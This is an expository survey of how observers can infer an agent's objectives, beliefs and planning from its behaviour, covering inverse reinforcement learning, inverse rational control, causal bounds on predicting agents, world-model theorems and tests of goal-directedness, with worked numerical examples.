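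After the first phase, the value lost by planning with the inferred reward provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In an environment outside the available set, there may be a further loss that more demonstrations cannot reduce. For example, if the same room is walled off in every maze the observer can use, the agent's behaviour will never show how much it values that room, and the observer may need to know this to plan well in a new maze where the room is open.

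Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as an observer who took the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. These mazes were useful because the agent wandered through them at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

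The advantage of choosing environments carefully over taking them in turn depends on the set of environments. In random MDPs where the environments all differed from each other about equally, the worst-case loss in new environments was 0.029 with careful choice and 0.032 with turns. When some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the losses were 0.13 and 0.20. The observer knew the amount of choice noise in all these tests. If the observer assumes the wrong amount, the guarantees still hold, but with an additional error.

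Often the observer has only one source of demonstrations, such as a single hospital, and must choose among the rewards that fit. To transfer a reward to a new environment, Hao and colleagues make this choice by fixing the average payoff of a reference policy in every state. In their test on the sepsis simulator, the reference policy always gave no treatment. With 2,500 recorded episodes from the original environment, inferring the reward and planning jointly rather than in sequence cut the mean squared error of estimated state values in the new environment from 83 to 7. The resulting treatment policy improved much less, with its loss falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

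These errors measure the distance from the correct answer for the chosen reference. A different reference can give a different correct answer once the transitions change, as it does for the bus manager. An observer who fixes the payoff for replacing at zero will predict 0.94 for the durable engine, and one who fixes it at 4 for worn engines and −4 for good ones will predict 0.88. Neither observer could find out which manager they were watching by estimating their own figure more precisely.

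## What can be predicted when the agent's beliefs are unknown?

An agent acts on its beliefs about the world. The results on reward ambiguity assumed that those beliefs were correct. Without that assumption, different combinations of objectives and beliefs can explain the same action, as with the bus manager who doubted that replacements would work.

Suppose somebody walks into a kitchen and heads for the cupboard, which contains biscuits. The milk is in the fridge. The person may want biscuits, or may want milk and wrongly believe that it is in the cupboard. The observer considers the two goals equally likely and thinks that one person in five is wrong about the milk. People head for the place that suits their goal and belief with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule then gives:

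| Goal | Where the person thinks the milk is | Prior | Chance of heading for the cupboard | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | Either place | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.776 |
| Milk | Cupboard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.155 |
| Milk | Fridge | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.069 |

Before the person gets there, somebody calls out that the milk is in the fridge, and the person chooses again. The chance that they now go to the fridge is 0.224 × 0.9 + 0.776 × 0.1 = 0.28. An observer who had assumed that the person knew where the milk was would have predicted 0.18.

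Later behaviour can help separate goals from beliefs. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people searching for objects, includes cases where someone walks past a container, fails to find what they want elsewhere, and still doesn't go back to look inside. They probably don't believe the object is in the container.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies the same calculation to a whole sequence of actions, with a prior for each combination of a goal and a history of beliefs. It then simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent knows the state of the world and only the observer is unsure of it. The agent's actions are then also evidence about the world. If the person in the kitchen is known to want milk and to know where it is, their heading for the cupboard suggests that the milk is there.

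### Inverse rational control

Inverse rational control infers an agent's objective and beliefs together when the agent sees only part of the state. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed it in *Inverse Rational Control* to study how animals forage. They model the animal with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the hidden state. It uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, from these observations. The belief plays the role that the state plays in an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman equation gives a value for each action under each belief.

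A "rational" agent here is one that plans well according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. The observer assumes that the agent knows the task's structure, for instance that food appears and disappears at constant rates, but may be wrong about the parameter values, such as those rates. The observer doesn't know which values the agent believes, or what its rewards and costs are.

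In the test, a simulated animal moved between two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random inside them, and each box showed a colour that unreliably indicated whether it held food. The animal could travel, wait, or press a button to open a box. It was wrong about every rate. In the first box, for example, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step, but the animal believed the probability was 0.20. Relative to a food reward of 1, each press subtracted 0.3 and each move subtracted 0.2.

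The observer had 5,000 steps of actions and observations, and alternated between two calculations:

1. Given the current guess about the animal's parameters, work out how probable each belief was at each step.
2. Adjust the parameters to make the record more probable, given those beliefs.

This procedure improves the fit on every round but may stop at a local optimum. Wu and colleagues recovered parameters close to the true ones for a simulated animal. A second simulated animal, given the inferred parameters, chose each action about as often as the first and waited about as long between presses.

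Some differences remained, and they partly cancelled each other out. Wu and colleagues describe a mismatch in which higher rates of food appearing and lower rates of it disappearing go with a stronger dislike of pressing the button. Optimism about food makes an animal press more and the dislike makes it press less, so wrong values for both can produce roughly the right number of presses. An animal with these values could still behave differently from one with the true values if an experimenter made the button easier to press.

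In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) extend the method to continuous movement. Their simulated agent steers through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly, and earns a reward if it stops close enough. Solving a new planning problem for every guess at the parameters would take too long, so they first train a neural network to plan well across the range of parameters. They then search that range for the values that best explain the recorded actions.

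Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring both the rewards and the agent's model of the dynamics is generally ill-posed. It becomes possible when the observer restricts both to a few parameters. In these two papers, the simulated agents belonged to the family of models that the observer was searching. A real animal might not belong to that family, and a good fit would not prove that it did. For example, the animal might wrongly believe that food in one box affects food in the other, and the observer could detect this belief only if the family included it.

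### Known utility, unknown causal model

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) put almost no restriction on the form of the agent's beliefs, but assume that the observer can see the agent's utility. They consider single decisions, for which the observer records the context C that the agent sees, its decision, the resulting utility Y (between 0 and 1), and perhaps other variables. The agent chooses whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its own structural causal model (SCM), which the observer doesn't know. This SCM is a description that fits the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not contain anything resembling it.

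To connect the agent's beliefs with the record, Bellot and colleagues assume grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision there:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables, and the hat marks the agent's model. The observer can estimate the right-hand side if the agent has tried every decision at least occasionally in every context. The observer can then predict what the agent will choose in the original environment.

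Now suppose the environment undergoes a shift σ. The preference gap between two decisions is the difference in utility that the agent expects from them after the shift:

Δ(d over d\*) = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d\*), c]

The observer cannot calculate this gap, but can look for its lowest value among all the SCMs that fit the record. If that value is above zero, the agent will not choose d\*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

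Theorem 1 of their paper covers shifts that set some variables Z to a fixed value z. In some of the recorded cases, Z already had that value. The intervention changes nothing in those cases, so a grounded agent expects the results that it has already seen. In the remaining cases the record doesn't show what would have happened with Z = z, and the agent may expect any utility from 0 to 1. Write m for the average recorded utility of decision d when the context is c and Z = z. Under the same decision, let q be the probability of context c together with Z = z, and u the probability that Z has some other value. The lowest and highest utilities that the agent could expect from d are then

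L(d) = mq / (q + u)

H(d) = (mq + u) / (q + u)

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if L(d) > H(d\*) for some pair of decisions d and d\*. When no pair satisfies this, Bellot and colleagues can construct two SCMs that both fit the record but in which the agent prefers different decisions. The agent is strongly predictable only if L for one decision exceeds H for all the others.

### Two treatments

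In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and Z is their blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1:

| Type | Z | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

The observer sees blood pressure, treatment and outcome, but not the type. The system has learned the effects of both treatments correctly. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everybody. Which treatment will it choose?

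There is no context to condition on, so the denominators in L and H equal 1. Patients with Z = 1 who recover make up 0.4 of the population under treatment 1 and 0.2 under treatment 0. Patients with Z = 0 make up 0.6 of the population, and we can't tell from the record how they would respond with Z = 1. The system may therefore expect a recovery rate from 0.4 to 1 with treatment 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 with treatment 0. The worst-case gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

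Bellot and colleagues give two models that the system might hold. In one, patients on the second drug recover 80 per cent of the time with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. In the other, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Both models reproduce the table above exactly, so a longer record would not help determine which one the system holds.

A more favourable record can make the system predictable, and predictions are safest for interventions that make an already common situation universal. If a share p of patients had Z = 1 under either treatment, the observer can rule out the worse treatment only if p times the difference in recovery rates among those patients is greater than 1 − p. With p = 0.4, this condition fails even if one treatment cured everybody and the other cured nobody. If p is 0.9 and these patients recover 70 per cent of the time with treatment 1 and 30 per cent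 with treatment 0, the worst-case gap is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26, so the system will choose treatment 1.

### More environments and vaguer shifts

Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the range. For each decision, the observer can use the highest L and the lowest H that any of the environments provides. Suppose an intervention will fix both blood pressure and diet, but only 36 per cent of patients in the original environment already have both values, which is too few to rule out any treatment. If the system has also learned the effects of its treatments in a hospital that fixed blood pressure, and 90 per cent of patients there already have the intended diet, a difference in recovery rates of just over 11 percentage points is enough to rule out the treatment with the lower rate.

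Less information about the shift has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent learns that blood pressure will now arise in a different way, without learning how. Bellot and colleagues prove that its preference gap could then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the record contains. They sort patients by how they would respond to each level of blood pressure. Any record is compatible with a model in which nobody recovers at both levels, and the agent may believe that the shift gives every patient the wrong level. It may also believe that everybody can recover at one level or the other, and that the shift gives every patient the right one. The new mechanism could depend on the treatment, so the agent might expect no patient to recover under one treatment and every patient to recover under the other.

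Partial information helps a little. The paper considers moving the system to an older population and telling it that 90 per cent of patients there have Z = 1, up from 40 per cent, but not why. For patients with Z = 1, the worst-case gaps are at least −0.55 and −1. These limits are not tight, so an agent may be more predictable than they suggest.

| Assumptions | Worst-case gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Worst-case gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
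|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, second drug sets Z to 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Same drug, beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same drug, agent pursues a proxy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older population, cause of the change unknown | −0.55 | −1 |
| Shift of an unknown kind | −1 | −1 |

The second row relaxes grounding by letting the system's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, which is the largest error in the probability of any event. Bellot and colleagues found the row's figures by sampling distributions at random within that distance. Random sampling can miss the extremes. If each treatment's distribution can be off by 0.1, the exact minimums are −0.6 and −0.9.

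In the third row, the system optimises its own measure of health instead of the marker that the observer records. The observer knows only that at least 90 per cent of patients with a good marker also count as healthy by the system's measure. This reduces the lowest expected utility of treatment 1 from 0.4 to 0.36. But every patient with a bad marker might also count as healthy, so the highest expected utility of treatment 0 rises to 1, and the worst-case gap is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. Under this assumption the gap can never be positive, because the highest expected utility of the alternative treatment is always 1. To rule out a treatment, the observer would also need an upper bound on how often patients with a bad marker count as healthy.

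Causal knowledge can strengthen predictions more than either relaxation weakens them. If the agent believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it will expect patients on the second drug to do as well as recorded patients with Z = 1 did. All of those recorded patients recovered with treatment 1 and half recovered with treatment 0, so the agent would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that no such hidden factor remains once the analyst accounts for another recorded variable, also narrows the bounds. The observer has to know that the agent shares the assumption, because the prediction depends on what the agent believes.

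### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether the agent believes that its decisions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use counterfactual definitions of both. A decision is fair to members of group 0 if the agent believes that they would have had the same expected utility as members of group 1. The fairness gap is the difference:

Ê[Y with decision d, had they been in group 1 | group 0, c] − Ê[Y with decision d | group 0, c]

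Grounding determines the second term but does not limit the first, because grounding concerns the effects of decisions, and nobody has seen what happens when a person's group changes. If members of group 0 have an average utility of 0.7, the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent considers its decision unfair or close to fair.

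This result depends on the definition. Direct discrimination compares the utility the agent would expect if somebody set the group to 1 or to 0 and held the other recorded characteristics fixed. Bellot and colleagues show that the record does limit this interventional quantity.

Harm compares two decisions, so grounding is more useful. Decision d harms a patient, relative to a default d₀, if the patient would have recovered with d₀ but does not recover with d. Write E and E₀ for the average recovery rates with d and d₀. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived tight bounds for probabilities of this kind, and these put the harm between

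max(0, E₀ − E) and min(E₀, 1 − E)

The corresponding formula in the paper by Bellot and colleagues doesn't match their definition of harm. It bounds the probability that a patient would recover whichever treatment they received, so it would give a harm of 1 if both treatments always worked.

In the medical example, 60 per cent of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40 per cent with treatment 0. A grounded system must therefore believe that giving treatment 0 instead of treatment 1 harms between 20 and 60 per cent of patients. It may believe that giving treatment 1 instead of treatment 0 harms anywhere between 0 and 40 per cent.

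### How much do the assumptions matter?

Bellot and colleagues list several limitations. Their bounds assume unlimited data, and may mislead when there is little data. The agent has to maximise expected utility, although they allow for one that notices a difference only above some threshold λ. The worst-case gap then has to exceed λ instead of zero. An agent trained never to choose certain actions, whatever their expected utility, would need a different analysis. They also leave out what the agent says about its plans, since its statements may not match its actions.

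They warn that the bounds may be unreliable in systems with feedback. An MDP has no circular causation, because each step affects only later ones. But the theorems cover one decision, while an agent in an MDP also has beliefs about how each later step will turn out, so an observer would have to allow for errors in all of those beliefs.

The bounds also allow for every model that fits the record, however strange. An observer with a prior over the agent's possible models could instead calculate a probability for each treatment, as in the kitchen example. This gives a prediction even when the bounds exclude nothing. But, as with reward functions, the record cannot change the odds between models that fit it equally well.

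### Do capable agents have accurate beliefs?

Grounding is a strong assumption about an arbitrary agent, but it is more plausible for a capable one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces a series of proofs supporting this. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a wide range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended this result to sequential decisions in 2025.

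*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many goals in a single environment. Its method uses an agent's policy and known goals to find the transition probabilities, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and transition probabilities to find the agent's goal.

For example, the observer can learn how often an agent thinks durable engines wear out by offering it a choice of two goals: the engine wears out in at most k of 100 trial months, or it wears out in more than k. The agent's first action commits it to one goal and so shows which it considers more likely. An agent that expects a durable engine to wear out one month in ten will choose "more than k" up to k = 9 and "at most k" from k = 10. The observer can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches.

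Suppose the agent achieves every goal with up to n successive parts at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in the inferred value is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 50, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the error bound is 0.11. For a rare event with p = 0.01 it is 0.02, so an agent this capable could still believe that the event never happens, or that it is three times as likely as it really is. An agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action need not know any transition probabilities, and its policy gives no information about them.

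Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem is about the true environment, but predicting what a mistaken agent will do requires the agent's own model of the environment. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers this model if the agent performs well by its own estimates of success. The procedure works only on agents that accept goals on request, so it can't be used on Harold Zurcher or most animals.

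Some predictions also require more than accurate transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which of two variables that change in the same step causes the other. Similarly, the medical system knows exactly what its treatments do, but it might hold either of two models of what blood pressure does. An observer could not predict its response to the second drug from its success at many goals. Success under many interventions on blood pressure would be much better evidence.

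Two papers from 2026 relax some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state. The estimates are less accurate for random agents, and δ must be below one half. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good average performance on a family of prediction tasks instead of a guarantee for every goal, and proves that an agent must still keep track of information that predicts what will happen.

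Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the original condition. They prove that if a deterministic agent without memory is at all short of optimal, it will fail any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. For transitions where the agent passes, the error is at most

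1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With the same values as before, this is 0.04 instead of 0.11. The test compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so the observer must already know that probability. Lu and colleagues prove that, for transitions outside the certified set, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the true one by a non-trivial amount. A delivery robot may therefore have accurate beliefs about the roads it uses well and poor ones about the rest. If somebody closes its usual road, the observer has to predict its choice among roads where its beliefs are least certain.

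## What if the agent does not plan as the model assumes?

The predictions so far have depended on a planner model, usually exact or Boltzmann. Real agents give in to temptation, follow habits or look only a few steps ahead, and some systems may not plan at all. An observer who uses the wrong planner model can attribute behavior to the agent's objective when it comes from how the agent plans.

### One record, several planners

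In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one possible planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward is.

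Their policies are deterministic, but the construction also works for the noisy bus manager. All four explanations in this table fit the maintenance log exactly:

| Planner | Reward | Chance of replacing a worn engine after a fee of 4 | Chance with a more durable engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, prefers high values | The running reward | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Boltzmann, prefers low values | The running reward times −1 | 0.34 or 0.99 | 0.94 |
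| Boltzmann, considers only this month | 2 for replacing a worn engine, 8 for keeping a good one | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Habit | None | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The manager in the second row reverses the sign of every reward and then prefers the worst action, so the two reversals cancel. If the observer also reverses the sign of the fee, the prediction is still 0.34, but if the observer enters the fee as an ordinary loss, this manager will seek it out and replace worn engines 99 per cent of the time.

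Observing the manager in other environments would help distinguish some of these explanations. With a more durable engine, for example, the first two managers would replace worn engines more often and the last two would not. But the first two would respond identically to any change in the transitions, so an observer who only wants to predict the effects of such changes does not need to tell them apart. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the manager. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with this problem, for an AI system that acts on a person's behalf. They show that, without assumptions about the person's planning, any policy the system follows could lose at least half as much value as the worst possible mistake.

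### Why simplicity is not enough

The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy, and this takes very little extra code. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest explanation of it.
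2. A little more code turns the policy into a habit with no reward, or into a planner that considers only the current step and earns 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes.
3. These trivial explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so an objective and its opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of the best one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes,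 so the explanation would contain judgements that the behaviour does not determine. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since for any explanation, one could design a language in which it is the shortest.

Simplicity may still help with prediction. If the shortest program that reproduces an agent's behaviour in many environments works by planning, it may also predict the agent's behaviour in a new one. The observer can use that program without deciding which part of it is the objective.

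### Adding assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rational behaviour that they cannot learn from behaviour alone. People regularly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions.

One option is to list known biases and infer which of them an agent has. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 on day 30. A naive discounter does not expect this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

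In an example from Evans and colleagues, a naive walker heads for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation at a doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks by one agent, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café visit only as noise.

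They also asked 120 people to explain the naive and sophisticated routes. The explanations involving temptation received the highest ratings. However, the participants had already seen the walker go to the café twice, which made a preference for doughnuts less plausible. The model's 0.59 is also weak evidence, and that figure rises if the observer initially thinks the agent is less likely to be very noisy.

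Another option is to study how the agent plans in tasks where the observer knows its objective, then use that knowledge to infer the objective in other tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. Observers can also ask people what they want, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers about their own values can change with details as minor as question order.

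### How much does a small error matter?

No planner model will be exactly right, so observers need to know how accurate it has to be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited data. The Boltzmann model yields a reward with the correct optimal policies as long as the real agent takes its best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. The exact model tolerates no errors, and none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

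That analysis does not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5.

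Their explanation uses an agent that can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the reward for going to the stop rises by 900 and the reward for continuing from there to the destination falls by 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.90, the changes cancel because 0.90 × 1,000 = 900. This is potential shaping, so the agent's behaviour does not change. But with a discount factor of 0.89, the changes add a net 10 to the value of stopping, which may be enough to make the agent stop when it otherwise wouldn't. An observer who assumes 0.90 can't tell the original reward function from the changed one.

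The example depends on very large rewards that almost cancel. If the observer knew that no reward could change by more than about 10, the leftover amount would be about 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They also have a worst case: when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the planner model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But this requires an agent whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the record. They prove that if the logarithm of each action probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least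 c, then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the policy

The error in the policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the agent visits. Under this condition, a better planner model gives a better guarantee about the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where an agent could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or risk a longer walk past lava to a goal of unknown value. The simulated agents either underestimated how often they would slip or were too impatient. An observer who doesn't know that an agent underestimates slipping may mistake its overconfidence for a strong desire to reach the goal. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the policy, and the results were similar in a lunar-landing game. The researchers also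 used landings by ten people, and the inferred reward improved as they moved the assumed planner step by step from near-optimal play towards a model of how the people played.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best, and their experiments infer a single number, such as the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so the reward can change greatly in the parts that the behaviour does not determine. Neither set of results guarantees good predictions for new environments. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so they measure the error in the reward itself rather than in the behaviour it predicts.

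In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming Boltzmann noise when the agent had some other bias made the inferred reward much worse. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better. An observer who knows that an agent is short-sighted should therefore model the short-sightedness, even with only a rough estimate of its strength.

### A hyperbolic discounter mistaken for an exponential one

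*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of how a wrong assumption about the agent's planning affects predictions. A customer can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. A member can then exercise, for a reward of −16 immediately and 30 one step later, or go home. The customer discounts a reward t steps away by a factor of 1 / (1 + t).

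Before buying, the customer values joining and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once a member, the customer values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive customer expects to exercise and therefore values buying at 1, while a sophisticated customer expects to go home and values it at −1.

Suppose both customers make Boltzmann choices with β = 1. The naive customer buys with probability 0.73 and the sophisticated one with probability 0.27. After joining, each exercises with probability 0.27.

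Now suppose an observer assumes exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9 and gives going home a reward of 0. Members usually skip the gym, so the observer infers that exercising is worth −1, including its later benefit. An exponential planner would foresee going home and expect no reward from the membership after buying it. To explain why the naive customer usually buys, the observer must infer a reward of 1 for the purchase itself. The customer therefore appears to enjoy buying memberships, although the true reward for buying is −1.

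The exponential model fits both customers' records perfectly. These are its predictions for how often they will buy a membership after various changes:

| Change | Naive, actual | Naive, predicted | Sophisticated, actual | Sophisticated, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Membership costs 1 less | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Members earn 2 for exercising | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
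| Members cannot skip the session | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The price cut affects only the purchase, so the model predicts its effect correctly. The other changes affect what happens later, and the model can get even the direction of their effects wrong. The sophisticated customer values a membership that prevents skipping because it removes a temptation, but the exponential model treats this rule as the loss of a useful option. If the customers were exponential discounters with a factor of 0.9, the record would identify the effects of all these changes, so the errors come entirely from the planner model.

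Even an observer who knows that the customers discount hyperbolically may be unable to predict how they would behave after a course that made them more consistent. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally does not identify the reward precisely enough to determine what an exponential discounter with the same reward would do.

### Testing whether a system has an objective

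All these planners pursue an objective, even if badly, but a system may also behave as if it had an objective without having one. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

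To test for this, they add a mechanism variable to the causal model for each ordinary variable. In the example of the mouse on ice, the ordinary variables include the direction the mouse chooses and where it ends up. The mechanism variables include how slippery the ice is and the rule the mouse follows. An experimenter changes one mechanism, runs enough trials for the mouse to learn, and checks whether its rule has changed. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that wants the cheese on the right will learn to head left, but a clockwork mouse built to go right will keep going right.

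This test can rule out that the bus manager acts purely from habit, but it can't distinguish a manager who maximizes a reward function from one who minimizes its negative, because both adapt in the same way. A negative result is hard to interpret because the system may have an objective but not have learned about the change. The answer also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. For example, a thermostat does not adapt to a rewired heater, but a system that includes the thermostat's designers would.

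*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the test requires the modeller to include mechanism variables and to say which variables might represent utility. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in an otherwise equivalent model without them. The paper instead proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The observer picks a candidate utility function, finds which of its softmax policies best predicts the system's choices, and measures how much better that policy predicts them than random guessing does.

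For one choice between two actions, the score ranges from 0 to 1 bit. If the candidate utility function favours replacing a worn engine, a manager who always replaces it scores 1, one who replaces it 88 per cent of the time scores 0.47, and one who decides by tossing a coin scores 0.

The observer needs to restrict the candidate utility functions. Otherwise, the observer could choose one that rewards whatever the system does, and every deterministic system would get the maximum score. The measure also depends only on the policy, so a planner and a lookup table that make the same choices get the same score. To distinguish them, the observer would have to change the environment and measure both again.

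### Did the agent intend the result?

Causal definitions of intention use a similar idea. For example, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would no longer prefer that action when the outcome was going to happen anyway.

Suppose the bus manager replaces a worn engine, and we want to know whether the manager intended to have a good engine next month. To find out, we can imagine that the company guarantees a good engine next month whatever the manager does. A manager with the running reward would then usually keep the worn engine, because keeping it earns 2 and replacing it earns nothing, so this manager had intended to get a good engine. A manager with the repair reward would still usually replace the engine, because replacing it earns 4 and keeping it earns 2, so this manager valued the replacement itself.

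The two managers leave identical maintenance logs, so the company can't tell from the logs what either of them intended. It could find out by offering the guarantee. With the guarantee in place and β = 1, the first manager would replace a worn engine with probability 0.12 and the second with probability 0.88.

### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that attempts to infer goals from behaviour or find them in a system's internal states both run into problems over what counts as a goal. It suggests studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of interacting agents.

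*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the related argument that an observer can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. The observer can say a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to roll downhill. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as requiring the description to be useful, and nothing in the system determines which principle to use.

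This criticism is correct about descriptions of existing behaviour. The four explanations fit the maintenance log equally well, and a measure of goal-directedness gives different results for different sets of candidate utilities. An observer who reports that a system "has" an objective without saying which alternatives they considered has left out part of the result.

The best reply is that only some attributions make new predictions. Saying that the broken thermostat wants 20 degrees adds nothing to saying that its output is always 20. Saying that the mouse wants the cheese, however, implies that it will change direction once it learns that the ice has changed, which anyone can check. The mouse's behavior determines the result, even though observers choose which goals to consider and which tests to run.

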